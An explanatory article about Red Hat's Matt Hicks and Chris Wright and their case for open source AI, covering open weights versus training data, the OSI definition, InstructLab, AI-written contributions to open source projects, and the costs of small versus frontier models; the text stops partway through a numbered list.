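# Matt Hicks and Chris Wright of Red Hat on open source AI

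## Who Hicks and Wright are, and what Red Hat sells

Matt Hicks is the chief executive of Red Hat, a software company in Raleigh, North Carolina, and Chris Wright is its chief technology officer. Red Hat built its business on Linux, an open source operating system that programmers at many companies write together and that anyone may use, study, change and share. Since late 2023 Hicks and Wright have argued in keynotes, interviews and blog posts that artificial intelligence should and will develop the way Linux did. Both are engineers who have spent most of their working lives on open source software, and the company they run makes its money from it.

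### Two careers

Hicks started out as a Linux administrator, as he said in his May 2024 keynote, much of which appears in CRN's *Red Hat CEO Hicks* (2024). He joined Red Hat in 2006 as a developer on its internal IT team and became one of the founding engineers of OpenShift, the company's platform for running applications on a customer's own machines, in rented cloud data centres, or across both. OpenShift builds on Kubernetes, an open source system that Google released in 2014. Kubernetes starts, stops and moves containers across large numbers of machines. A container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. Hicks later headed all of Red Hat's products and engineering, and became chief executive in July 2022.

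In the early 1990s Wright looked after Unix systems, and because he could not take those machines home, he put Linux on an ordinary PC, as he recalled in ADMIN's *Hats Off* (2018). He moved into telecoms software, where systems have to keep working when parts of them fail, and then to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) addressed a partly political problem. Better ways of controlling what each program may access already existed, but none had been accepted into mainstream systems because security specialists could not agree on which was right. The paper proposed a common framework that rival schemes could plug into. What Red Hat now sells for AI seems to follow the same design, with a shared layer and competing products on top.

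Red Hat hired Wright in about 2006 for his knowledge of virtualization, which later became important to the company's finances. OpenStack's conference programme still listed him as "Chief Technologist" in 2017 (*Chris Wright*, 2017), but he had become chief technology officer by 2018. He also leads Red Hat's global engineering.

### Earning money from free software

Anyone may copy open source software, so Red Hat sells testing and support rather than copies. In the upstream projects, where programmers develop the software publicly, versions change quickly and nobody is obliged to support users. Red Hat picks a version, tests it, and sells subscriptions that promise years of support and repairs. The company once let people download its Red Hat Linux freely. Paul Cormier, Hicks's predecessor, led the change to a subscription product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

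Much of what subscribers get is routine but valuable maintenance. A bank with an old version of the system in production does not want to replace it just to fix a security hole, so Red Hat's engineers adapt the fix to the old version. 邹 (2026), in *红帽：以开放平台填平AI生产化鸿沟*, describes how the company adapts a patch for version 10 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux to versions 9, 8, 7 and even 6, and also contributes it to the upstream projects. The licence allows competitors to do the same, but customers pay Red Hat because it does this work reliably.

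Red Hat says its annual revenue rose from a little over $500 million to almost $3 billion by the 2018 fiscal year. IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019, and Hicks reports to IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna. In an undated interview for FastForward's *Red Hat’s CTO sees AI as next step for company’s open approach*, Wright compared the relationship to a partnership with an outside software firm, since many IBM products run on Red Hat's. But he said the two companies work more closely on AI, where Red Hat has turned IBM research into products. As a result, some of the open models Hicks recommends to customers, the Granite family, come from IBM.

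### Programs, models and weights

A conventional program is a set of instructions that people write, called source code. Open source licences make this code available, so anyone who reads it can find out why the program behaves as it does and change the lines responsible. Linux has about thirty million lines, according to a February 2025 post by Wright for Red Hat. Developers create a language model instead by gathering training data, usually an enormous quantity of text, and running a procedure that has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its next prediction slightly better. After a very large number of repetitions, the resulting values are the model's weights. The Granite code models that IBM released in May 2024 have between 3 billion and 34 billion weights. An engineer who reads the weights learns almost nothing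 of what she could learn from source code, because no single number stands for a fact or a rule. To change the model, she fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's old support cases to make a better help-desk assistant. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Developers train a given version once, but inference uses computing time for every question for as long as anyone uses the model.

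Developers deliver their models either as an online service or as a file to download. With a service, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the customer sends text over the internet, receives text back and typically pays by the token. The developer can improve, reprice or withdraw the model, and can cut off a user who abuses it. An open-weight model is a file to download. Whoever has the file can run it without any text leaving the building, fine-tune it and keep the same version indefinitely, but must find the hardware and staff, and the developer cannot recall the file. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, since the developer may keep the training data secret and attach conditions to the licence. In his May 2024 keynote, Hicks called Meta's release of its Llama model "a tectonic shift", then credited the French company Mistral with going further by releasing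 a model under the Apache licence, a standard open source licence that leaves users free to do what they like with the model.

### What Red Hat sells for AI

Red Hat sells the software between the chips and the models. Victor Tsao, who heads its Greater China business, describes the industry as a five-layer cake: energy, hardware, infrastructure software, models, and applications and agents. He said Red Hat wants the middle layer at a Beijing briefing, which 李 (2026) reported in November in *红帽的“解锁”哲学*. Red Hat promises customers that they can change the chip, cloud, model or agent without rebuilding the rest.

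The core product is Red Hat AI Inference, which runs models in containers on many kinds of Linux and Kubernetes systems. Its engine is vLLM, an open source program that answers requests from many users at once and gets more work out of each expensive chip. Under Hicks, Red Hat increased its influence over vLLM by buying Neural Magic. IBM's biography page, *Matt Hicks*, lists the purchase among his achievements. A larger package, Red Hat AI Enterprise, adds features for big organisations. According to Techzine, Wright says these include security, guardrails (filters on what goes into and comes out of a model) and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). By November 2026 the platform supported more than twenty open models in over 700 versions, 邹 reports, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The insurer Taikang uses it to pool chips of different makes and to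 deploy those two models faster.

Wright explained at a press briefing in May 2024 why Red Hat sells software that runs anywhere. He said that companies will not train models where they run them, and that customers were asking "overwhelmingly" for one system to manage both (SiliconANGLE, *Red Hat outlines a vision for evolving AI models with open-source communities*, 2024).

The commercial interest in all this is plain. A company that buys its answers from an online service has no need of Red Hat's inference software. A company that downloads a model does need something to run it on, and Red Hat sells that. So the main positions that Hicks and Wright defend in public would, if customers and governments accepted them, bring Red Hat business:

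- If developers publish their weights, Red Hat's platform has more models to run.
- If small models are good enough, they fit on servers that customers already own, where Red Hat's software is often already installed.
- If companies use many models in many places, somebody has to manage the mixture.
- If a model can count as open source without its training data, as Wright holds, then Red Hat can sell Granite and models like it under that name.

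In May 2026 the analyst Steven Dickens told Fierce Network that Red Hat was making "a deliberate play to own the operating layer for enterprise AI". He still thought the case for open models was good, arguing that no customer's compliance team can fully audit a proprietary model. Hicks and Wright were both working on open source software long before Red Hat had any AI to sell, so the company's commercial interest doesn't settle whether their conviction or the product came first. That interest is a reason to give less weight to Red Hat's claims about its own results than to measurements by people without a commercial stake.

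Virtualization still contributes more than AI to the growth of OpenShift, Red Hat's best-known platform. Virtualization imitates whole computers in software so that one physical server can do the work of several. VMware long dominated the market, but after the chip company Broadcom bought it in late 2023 and changed its licences, many customers faced much higher bills and looked for alternatives, including OpenShift. LeMagIT's *Red Hat voit l’IA comme un cheval de Troie pour OpenShift* (2026) reported in November that Red Hat readily admits virtualization's larger role, and that AI serves as an argument for getting companies to modernise their existing applications.

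Figures from earlier in the year fit that account. According to CRN's *Red Hat Summit 2026* (2026), OpenShift had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue by May and was growing at a percentage rate in the high twenties. The number of virtual machines on the platform had grown more than fivefold in 2025. CRN puts recurring revenue from virtualization at over "$600 billion", which must be a slip for million, since all of IBM took in $17.1 billion in the third quarter. Hicks told CRN that replacing VMware was "a tremendous market opportunity". The demand may last. According to a Red Hat manager in Techzine's *Red Hat OpenShift gaat taai virtualisatie-hoofdpijndossier te lijf*, large organisations often sign virtualization contracts for five to eight years, so the price rises are only now reaching some of them.

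Krishna, by contrast, told financial analysts in October 2026 that OpenShift adoption had strengthened as organisations scaled up AI applications and agents, as Kovar (2026) reported in *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*. He reasoned that companies have to rewrite old applications to use AI, and then need somewhere to run them. That may well be true of some customers, but IBM (2026) gives investors a single growth figure for Red Hat, 11 percent for the quarter, which doesn't separate out growth due to AI. The admission to LeMagIT is more credible, because software companies in 2026 had a strong incentive to credit AI with their growth. Red Hat's AI business still depends largely on demand in the coming years.

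### The comparison with Linux

Hicks made an early public statement of that bet in December 2023, when IBM, Meta and more than fifty other organisations launched the AI Alliance to promote "open innovation" and "open science" in AI. Red Hat was a founding member. According to WRAL TechWire, the group planned to build benchmarks and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, support open models and the software for AI chips, and inform policymakers. "Collaboration and open innovation have always been true catalysts for progress," Hicks said. He appealed to history without giving examples, and he did not say what a developer would have to open. Steven Huels, another Red Hat executive, was more explicit in the company's announcement, writing that open source had been the driving influence behind data centres and the cloud and was now the driving force in AI.

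At the Red Hat Summit in Denver in May 2024, Hicks predicted that "AI won't be built by a single vendor" and wouldn't revolve around "a single monolithic model". He said people would run it everywhere and that it would be based on open source. His reason was how fast ideas now spread. Twenty years earlier, he said, an academic breakthrough took "about 10 years to never" to reach mainstream software. Since then researchers had started publishing their work as open source, and getting from a breakthrough to a working model seemed to take a week. Each release also gave the next group something to build on, starting with Meta's Llama, then Mistral's models, then Hugging Face, the site where researchers share models and data. If he was right, no single company could expect to stay ahead of everyone else's researchers for long.

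The prediction has two parts, and the first could come true without the second. If several rival companies each sold their own closed model as a service, Hicks would be right about the single vendor and wrong about open source. The Linux precedent fits the software that runs models very well, because vLLM is ordinary source code and competitors have good reason to share the cost of maintaining it, as they did with Linux and Kubernetes. Red Hat, IBM and Google already work together on llm-d, a related project that spreads inference over many machines. The precedent fits the models themselves less well. A company that sells access to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, gives up far more by publishing the weights than a hardware maker gives up by contributing to Linux, because the weights are its product.

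Wright makes the same comparison more cautiously. In the February 2025 post, he called Linux the most successful software to date and wrote that open source principles could have the same impact on AI "if done the right way", but he acknowledged that the industry was divided over what the right way is. One dispute is over what a developer must release before a model counts as open source. Wright's minimum is openly licensed weights together with open source software. A second dispute is over whether small models, which Hicks presents as cheaper to train and run, can replace frontier models in business use. A third is over whether publishing weights makes AI safer or more dangerous, and in 2026 this became a dispute over whether to restrict open weights at all.

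## Model weights, training data and what a community can change

Open source developers publish source code because it is the "preferred form" for modifying a program. In his February 2025 post for Red Hat, Wright argued that the preferred form for modifying a language model is its weights.

### Wright's minimum

Wright rejects the idea that training data is a model's source code, even though training turns data into weights much as a compiler turns source code into a program. The data is usually vast, the training process is complicated, and any one item in the data has only a "tenuous and indirect connection" to the finished weights and to what the model does. An engineer could not improve a model's answers about tax law by editing a few pages among trillions of tokens.

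Wright says that most of the community's improvements to models don't involve the original training data. People alter the weights directly or fine-tune the model. To keep doing that, they need the weights and all the permissions that an open source licence gives, so his minimum for open source AI is weights under such a licence, combined with open source software components. He calls this a starting point, encourages developers to be more transparent about training, and says he isn't attempting a formal definition.

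Four months earlier, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open source software, had issued its Open Source AI Definition. It also relies on the idea of a preferred form, but includes more in it. A developer must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. It must also list the data that is publicly available or on sale, and say where to get it. The datasets themselves can stay private. The same requirements apply to anything described as "Open Source weights", so a model that meets only Wright's minimum doesn't qualify for that narrower name either.

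### The case for knowing the data

OpenForum Europe, a think tank that works on open technology, gives a good reason for the extra requirement. Nobody can understand a model by reading its weights, so permission to modify it is not enough. Someone who wants to check it for unwanted bias also needs to know what data it was trained on. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Capacity Media in *Show Your Training Data* that the definition "supports the needs of independent machine learning researchers".

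Other critics want developers to release all the training data. Without it, they argue in Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion*, nobody can fully reproduce a model, and transparency and security suffer. If developers only describe the data, outsiders have to trust that the description is accurate, and they cannot search the data for text that somebody planted to make the model misbehave.

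The OSI conceded part of this in *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, which accepted that data anyone can reshare is the best way to let users study a system. But laws that permit training on data often forbid passing it on, and privacy rules give people control over information about their health. The blog Bitmason, whose author has written for Red Hat's research magazine, defends Wright on similar grounds, arguing that a rule requiring every dataset to be public would exclude useful models trained on health records. The author admits that companies make much the same pragmatic case for software licences that fall short of open source.

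These objections count against compulsory release of the training data, but much less against the OSI's rule, which already lets developers keep unshareable data private. Wright's argument has a similar gap. He shows that training data *alone* is not the preferred form for changing a model, but the OSI asks for data information in addition to the weights and code, and some changes may still require the data.

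His observation that most improvements don't involve changing the training data seems right, but this is partly a result of what developers have chosen to publish. Few people could have experimented with changes to datasets they had never seen.

### Disagreement among Red Hat's own people

*What should open source AI mean?* (Brooks, Craven and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in Red Hat's research magazine, contains a better argument for working from weights. Jason Brooks, a manager in the company's open source programme office, bases it on cost. Anyone with a laptop can download the Linux kernel, patch it, compile it and run the result, but changing a typical language model by retraining it from its data would take hardware and staff that only a very large organisation has. Brooks grants that starting from finished weights may feel "like buying a car with the hood welded shut". But small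 projects and individuals modify these models and share them, and he says anyone can audit a model by running it.

Erik Erlandson, head of AI and data science in the office that Wright leads, is less satisfied. He writes in the same roundtable that open weights are a "powerful enabler" but don't fully deliver transparency or reproducibility. With open source software, people can see how to build a program and rebuild it themselves. Few developers of language models publish detailed information about their pre-training data or the code that ran the training. If they did, Erlandson argues, anyone could audit the data and methods for bias, safety and fairness. He tells companies that fear giving too much away that customers who have the ingredients will still pay a company that has the machines and the experience, as Red Hat's own business shows.

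Brooks and Erlandson are both right, but about different tasks. With the weights alone, a bank can fine-tune a model or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. It can also test for discrimination by submitting pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. But it can run that test on a closed online service too, so Brooks's case for open weights is weaker on auditing than on modification. For auditing, having the weights mainly assures the bank that the model won't change between tests.

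If the test does find discrimination, the bank can try to train it away, but it can't trace the cause to a particular set of documents without the training data or a very good account of it. People also need the data or such an account to establish whether the model did well in an exam because it had trained on the questions, or whether the developer used a particular author's books. They need it too if they want a model that never learned from those books, because they have to leave the books out and train again.

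Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, proposes in the roundtable to let such differences decide how open a model should be. He borrows the principle of subsidiarity, which gives control to the most local community able to make its own decisions. A campaign group that wants a customised assistant needs only the architecture and weights. University researchers who study exactly how a model works need the training data too. Scheirer would call both cases open source "in some sense". This is sensible advice to developers about what to publish, but it is less useful as a label, because a buyer who reads "open source" wouldn't know whether the training data was included.

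Richard Fontana, Red Hat's principal commercial counsel, would start with the licence. At a Linux Foundation meeting in November 2024, he said that the equivalent of source code for AI "is not clear" and that requiring open training data was "highly impractical" for large language models, according to Vaughan-Nichols in *Red Hat's take on open-source AI*. He was also worried about lawsuits, because a developer who publishes a detailed list of its data shows copyright owners what they could sue over, and the law on training with public text is unsettled. Unlike the privacy objection, this one applies to the OSI's rule, which requires such disclosure. But it is an awkward defence of secrecy, since the people whose work is in the data have the strongest interest in knowing it is there.

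Fontana ran for the OSI's board in 2025 on a joint platform that called for repealing the AI definition, speaking for himself and not for Red Hat. In *What do you think of the Open Source AI Definition?*, pchestek asked the candidates for their views. Fontana replied that the OSI should have concentrated on models with restrictive licences. Meta's Llama was the main example in the discussion. He argued that, whatever one thinks about data, a licence is not open source if it bans users in the European Union, forbids certain uses or makes some categories of user seek special permission. In his view, the OSI could have said so under its old rules for software and taken another five or ten years over the rest.

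Another participant pointed out that in the meantime a developer could publish weights and the code to run them, withhold everything else and call the result open source. Fontana accepted that people might have to tolerate this for a while, even if the community later came to see it as a misuse of the term. Wright's minimum would allow such a release to be called open source now. According to a petition quoted by FOSS Force (2025), the OSI excluded all votes for Fontana and his running mate before it published the election results, so the election did not measure support for repeal.

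### DeepSeek as a test

Wright's post criticised one developer by name, the Chinese company DeepSeek, because "the model's license doesn't clarify how it was produced". He presumably meant R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek (2025) had released that January under the MIT licence, a short open source licence with very few conditions. The company invited people to use the weights and to train other models on R1's answers. A participant in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the OSI's forum, noted that the company's previous models had used DeepSeek's own licence.

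R1 therefore meets the first half of Wright's minimum. Wright doesn't define "open source software components" in the post, so whether R1 meets the second half depends on how the phrase is read. If he means that people must be able to run and fine-tune the model with open source software, R1 passes, and Red Hat itself supports DeepSeek's models on a platform built around vLLM. If he means that developers must publish the software they used to make the model, R1 fails, because the OSAI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, found no training code in R1's repository. The first reading fits his reasoning better, since he was concerned with changing models, not recreating them.

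On that reading, R1 is open source AI by Wright's standard, and he is complaining about the lack of something his standard doesn't require. Ordinary open source licences don't include an explanation of how a work was made. He found that R1 lacked what the OSI calls "data information". The OSAI Index lists R1's pre-training data only as 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English, and its later training data as 1.5 million examples of unspecified origin. DeepSeek published papers on its methods, and a participant in pchestek's thread said these were good enough for outsiders to start reproducing R1 without the data.

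DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models in 2026, again with open weights and the MIT licence, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The technical paper gives some details of the training data, but the model card refers broadly to "high-quality, large-scale, and diverse data sources".

IBM's Granite models go further than Wright's minimum. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist of IBM Research, said in May 2024 that the company had released them under the Apache 2 licence and disclosed what data went into them. So Red Hat could have set a stricter minimum without obviously excluding the models it promotes most.

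### InstructLab, an attempt at shared improvement

Publishing weights lets thousands of people change a model separately. Linux developers do the harder job of combining their changes in one kernel that everybody uses. AI Alliance's *InstructLab* explains that this is difficult with models because each contribution arrives as a fork, a separate copy, and users have to pick the copy that suits them best. Hicks made the same point to the analyst firm RedMonk in May 2024. He said that fine-tuned models were hard to work on together, and that the ability to build on each other's changes would make AI like Linux.

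InstructLab, which Red Hat and IBM announced that month, was their attempt to provide it. A contributor would write a short file of questions and answers and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Red Hat (2024) promised regular releases of models built with these contributions, and Hicks said the company would do the heavy computing. He expected some businesses to contribute out of self-interest. For example, a startup could reach developers by teaching the models about its new programming tool. He compared this to search engine optimisation.

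The method came from researchers at IBM and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024), in *LAB*. It begins with a taxonomy, a tree of things that a model should know or be able to do. To add a task, someone creates a new leaf on the tree and attaches one to three examples. A second model, the teacher, then does most of the writing:

- For a skill, the teacher writes many new questions in the style of the examples and discards those that are off-topic, harmful or impossible for a language model to answer. It then writes answers and grades each pair from 1 to 3, and the weak ones go too.
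- For knowledge, the teacher also receives documents on the subject, such as a manual. It writes questions and answers from them and checks that the answers stick to the text. In this way it can produce lessons on subjects that it never learned.

The researchers then trained the student model in stages, first on short factual answers, then on longer answers and basic skills, and finally on tasks that combine the two. Each later stage included material from the earlier ones, because a model trained only on new examples tends to lose what it learned before.

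They used Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the teacher and generated 1.2 million examples, then used these to tune Meta's Llama 2 (13 billion weights) and Mistral 7B (7 billion). On MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of ten, the tuned Mistral scored 7.66. The best rival built on the same model, taught by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4, scored 7.34. The tuned Llama practically tied with its best rival, 7.23 to 7.20. On school mathematics problems, it got 40 percent right, while another rival taught by GPT-4 got 48 percent.

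These results are for early 2024 models that newer ones have long since overtaken, but they support one part of Wright's case. The researchers improved both models without their training data, which neither Meta nor Mistral had published. They ran the whole process themselves, though, so the scores are not evidence that volunteers would write good examples or that maintainers could combine them.

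In February 2025 Wright was still presenting InstructLab as a way to build a shared model that anyone could improve, but the project no longer takes public contributions of that kind. On 2 September 2025 it announced that it would split into separate components and serve "primarily as a framework SDK for model tuning", a kit for developers who tune their own models. The taxonomy repository, where people had sent their questions and answers, is now a read-only archive. The repository for *Taxonomy Schema*, the software that checked the format of those files, closed on 9 September and is also a read-only archive.

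The announcement cites "evolving technical needs" but doesn't say how much the public contributions had improved the models. The technique survives in Red Hat's products. Help Net Security's *Red Hat AI 3 helps enterprises scale AI workloads across hybrid environments* reports that the company built a model customisation toolkit on InstructLab's functions. Outsiders can still contribute code to the tools, and a company can still teach a model about its own business. But the part that most resembled Linux, in which strangers improved one common model, lasted about sixteen months. Wright's minimum lets people fork a model, but Red Hat has not yet found a lasting way to merge the forks.

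### AI-written code and the people who review it

Open source software has the opposite problem, with more contributions than its maintainers can comfortably read. Writing a patch used to take enough effort to discourage people who didn't understand the project. An AI model can now produce one in minutes, and it often looks plausible, but a maintainer still has to check whether it is correct. This also matters for Wright's position on models, because the minimum he sets includes software from projects like these.

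Chris Wright said in December 2025, in Fierce Network's *Red Hat's CTO keeps an 'open' mind on AI*, that maintainers were already burning out under demands for faster releases and security fixes, and that AI-generated code "of varying quality and high volume" could make this worse. He proposes using AI for reviewing, testing and documentation as a "force multiplier for maintainers". In a post for Red Hat, he and a colleague describe the underlying difficulty as "too many projects, not enough maintainers". The post also sets rules for Red Hat's engineers, who must understand AI-assisted code as if they had written it themselves, should mark substantial AI help, and must respect projects that ban it.

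Brian Proffitt, another Red Hat manager, prefers to slow contributors down a little. In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), a video that Red Hat sponsored, he describes "human speed bumps", which are forms where contributors say whether AI wrote the patch and, if so, what the prompt was. He says the evidence that they help is so far anecdotal.

Better figures came on 20 October 2026 from a Linux Foundation survey sponsored by Red Hat. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that the survey sampled 234 open source contributors and maintainers. According to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59 percent of maintainers had seen contributions grow since generative AI took off. They judged 25 percent of incoming pull requests to be "AI slop", meaning low-quality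 machine-made work. In projects with more than fifty contributors, the figures were 69 and 31 percent.

Carter writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64 percent of maintainers in those large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer, and that burnout had replaced code quality as their main worry. But 71 percent of all maintainers thought AI made it easier to contribute. Rudra (2026) reports in *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI* that only 35 percent of projects had a formal policy permitting AI contributions, and Zorz adds that one in ten bans them.

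The sample is small, especially for large projects, and maintainers estimated the share of slop themselves, without anyone inspecting the pull requests. Within those limits, the survey gives Wright's remedy mixed support. People who use AI reported that it cut their reviewing time by more than 40 percent. But three in four maintainers already use it to vet pull requests, and most of those in large projects still say reviews have got longer. The most likely explanation is that AI speeds up each review but also increases the number of pull requests, including those that are hard to judge.

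The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more encouraging. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in 2025 that AI slop was overwhelming the project's security reports. Zorz writes that by April 2026 Stenberg said the slop had stopped and that curl was receiving "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", almost all written with AI's help, though someone still has to read them.

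## Small models against frontier models

The right to run and change a model is worth little to a company if the models it can afford to run aren't good enough for its work. Hicks has argued since 2024 that such models are good enough for most business tasks, and that companies waste money by sending routine questions to frontier models. His argument is partly about openness and partly about size, which need separate evidence. Open-weight models now range from less than 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion weights, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). A good score for the largest is weak evidence of how well a model that runs on a laptop would perform.

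### Hicks's case for small models

In a November 2024 essay for Red Hat, Hicks argued that small models are cheaper to train and run, and easier to adapt. They contain a lot of general knowledge about language and business, but "almost by definition, they don't understand your business". A company therefore gains its advantage by training them further on its own data, for which he recommended InstructLab. He also wanted companies to be free to run the trained model on any make of chip, in their own buildings or in a cloud. His example was IBM's Granite 3.0, a family of models with 1 to 8 billion weights that ran on anything from a laptop to a standard server with GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He expected this to spread AI through businesses, as easy access had spread Linux.

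The essay also announced Red Hat's agreement to buy Neural Magic. Nir Shavit, an MIT professor, and Alex Matveev, a former MIT researcher, had founded the company to make AI less dependent on scarce, expensive GPUs. Its engineers first made models run fast on ordinary processors, then turned to GPUs during the generative AI boom and contributed to vLLM, the inference engine that Red Hat now builds on. They specialised in making models smaller, using methods that Hicks said included quantization and sparsification.

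Quantization stores each weight less precisely, going from 32 bits per weight down to 16, 8 or even 4, as Techzine explains. A model with 8 billion weights fills 32 gigabytes of memory at 32 bits but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a good laptop can hold. But 4 bits can represent only sixteen values, so the software has to round every weight to one of them. Sparsification sets the least important weights to zero so that the chip can skip them. This saves time only if the chip and its software can skip zeros efficiently, which often requires the zeros to fall in a regular pattern.

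Hicks wrote that sparsification shrinks a model "without sacrificing accuracy or performance", which is too strong as a general rule. Both methods discard information, and the loss depends on the task and on how much the engineers compress the model, so a company has to test the compressed model on its own work.

By May 2025 Hicks was talking less about hardware and more about the cost of each answer. That cost "will be the competition for the next few years," he said at an IBM conference, according to CRN's *Red Hat CEO Hicks Calls AI Costs 'The Competition'* (2025). He called it "a game of pennies and fractions of pennies." Saving a tenth of a cent per question makes no difference in a trial but comes to $1 million over a billion questions.

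### One hundredth of the cost

*Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks* (2025), TBPN Digest's paraphrased summary of a December 2025 interview, gives Hicks's working estimate that 70 to 80 percent of what businesses spend on frontier models could move to smaller open models at roughly one hundredth of the cost. He described "three Ps" of adoption: possibility, production and profit. A company uses a frontier model to find out whether an idea is possible, then switches to a small specialised model for production, provided the task is defined and repetitive, such as processing documents, interpreting policies or extracting data.

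Suppose a company spends $100 on frontier models and moves 70 percent of that work to small models that are 100 times cheaper. It then pays $30 for the remaining work and 70 cents for the small models, or about 31 percent of its old bill. If it moves 80 percent, it pays about 21 percent. Both figures leave out new hardware and staff. Even if the small models were free, the bill would only fall to 30 or 20 percent, so Hicks's estimate depends much more on how much work can move than on whether the small models are 100 times cheaper or only 10.

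Price does matter if a company moves to a large open-weight model instead. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight model near the frontier cost about 15 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90 percent less. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model in September cost 40 percent less than the leading closed one.

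| Cost of the replacement, compared with the frontier model | New bill if 70% of spending moves | New bill if 80% moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Hicks's estimate) | 31% | 21% |
| 10% (DeepSeek V4 Flash, from Tunguz) | 37% | 28% |
| 60% (best open-weight model, from Mozilla) | 72% | 68% |
| 85% (median open-weight model near the frontier, from Tunguz) | 90% | 88% |

Hicks's factor of 100 comes from a rule of thumb that a model with a hundredth of the weights costs about a hundredth as much to run. The rule has a sound basis, because to produce one token, the chip has to fetch each weight in use from memory, multiply by it and add the result to a running total. Fewer weights mean proportionally less work.

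But many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active at a time. The model needs enough memory for all 235 billion, but the computation for each token is closer to that of a 22-billion-weight model. Anyone who compares total sizes will therefore overestimate how much computation a smaller model saves.

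The rule also gives only the cost per token, while a business cares about the cost of a finished task. If a small model needs ten times as many tokens because it reasons longer or has to try again, a hundredfold saving per token becomes a tenfold saving per task. Paying an employee to correct mistakes can cost more than the tokens did. The price of an online service also includes the seller's profit, which has no fixed relation to the number of weights.

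### Wright's token argument

In May 2026 Wright argued that companies could not simply wait for frontier models to get cheaper. According to figures of his reported by Techzine, the price of a token falls by 75 to 90 percent a year, but the number of tokens businesses use grows by more than 500 percent. By his figures, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, use 10 to 20 times as many tokens as standard models, and agents multiply that by another five.

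Combining the last two figures, a reasoning agent uses 50 to 100 times as many tokens as a standard model. A year of price cuts makes each token 4 to 10 times cheaper, so a company that replaces a standard model with a reasoning agent would pay 5 to 25 times as much per task as it did a year earlier. Prices would have to fall at Wright's rates for roughly 20 to 40 months in total to cancel the increase. The agent may be doing a far more valuable job, though, which could justify the larger bill.

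His figures for total use are less alarming. Growth of 500 percent means six times as many tokens. If the price per token falls by 75 percent, the total bill rises by half, but if it falls by 90 percent, the bill drops by 40 percent. Techzine writes that growth in volume more than offsets falling prices. At 500 percent growth, that is true only if prices fall by less than about 83 percent a year.

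Other evidence suggests that prices are falling more slowly than Wright said, which supports his conclusion. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by about two-thirds a year. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for people who manage technology spending, reports that price cuts have slowed and are concentrated in basic models rather than frontier ones. But it estimates that reasoning and agents multiply token use by 5 to 30, well below Wright's combined figure.

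The bill for AI tools can grow quickly. Uber gave its engineers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in December 2025 and had used up its 2026 AI budget by April, according to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Burn after prompting* (2026). But Uber had also ranked engineers on internal leaderboards by how much they used the tool, a practice it could have ended without buying servers.

Wright advises companies to stop being only a "token consumer" and become a "token provider". In a post for Red Hat, he says this means owning the inference infrastructure, sending each query to the cheapest suitable model and running some models in-house. Another Red Hat post recommends starting with a router, a program that directs each request from the company's applications to a model. The company can then replace one model at a time without rewriting its applications. Stephen Watt, an engineer in Wright's office, said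 in SiliconANGLE's *AI’s easy on-ramp has become a costly exit problem for enterprises* (2026) that a company would be "crazy" not to start with a frontier provider and, past a certain scale, crazy to stay.

Scale matters because a company that runs its own models pays a largely fixed cost instead of a charge per token. A GPU costs about the same whether it is busy or idle, so each token costs more if the machine sits unused overnight. Software such as vLLM and llm-d lowers the cost per token, and Red Hat credits llm-d with tripling output in a year.

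Red Hat's customers haven't yet given good figures for the saving. In TechTarget's *IT orgs face tricky cost calculus for self-hosted AI inference*, Pascal Guerineau of BNP Paribas said that running models in-house cost the bank less overall than the cloud. The bank processes about 1.5 billion tokens a day, which is enough for ownership to save money. But he said the exact saving was hard to work out, because the bank had to count years of server costs, data centres and network staff. Joseph McConnell of the defence company Northrop Grumman said, "we haven't done the math yet". Both were speaking at Red Hat's own conference, where the company would have welcomed evidence of a large saving.

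Developers also find open models harder to put into service. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about obstacles, 27 percent of developers named the cost of infrastructure or computing, and only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, blames poor tools. That is encouraging for Red Hat, which sells such tools, but customers will spend part of what they save on tokens to buy and run them.

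### Red Hat's own agents

Hicks's main evidence that companies can make the switch is Red Hat's internal "deep research" system. It began with 10 agents, all using frontier models. By May 2026 it had nearly 200, and 85 percent of their calls went to open-weight models on Red Hat's infrastructure. Ashley and Patience (2026), in *Red Hat Brings Developers, Product, and Operations to the Center*, describe the order in which the company replaced the frontier models:

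1. document search
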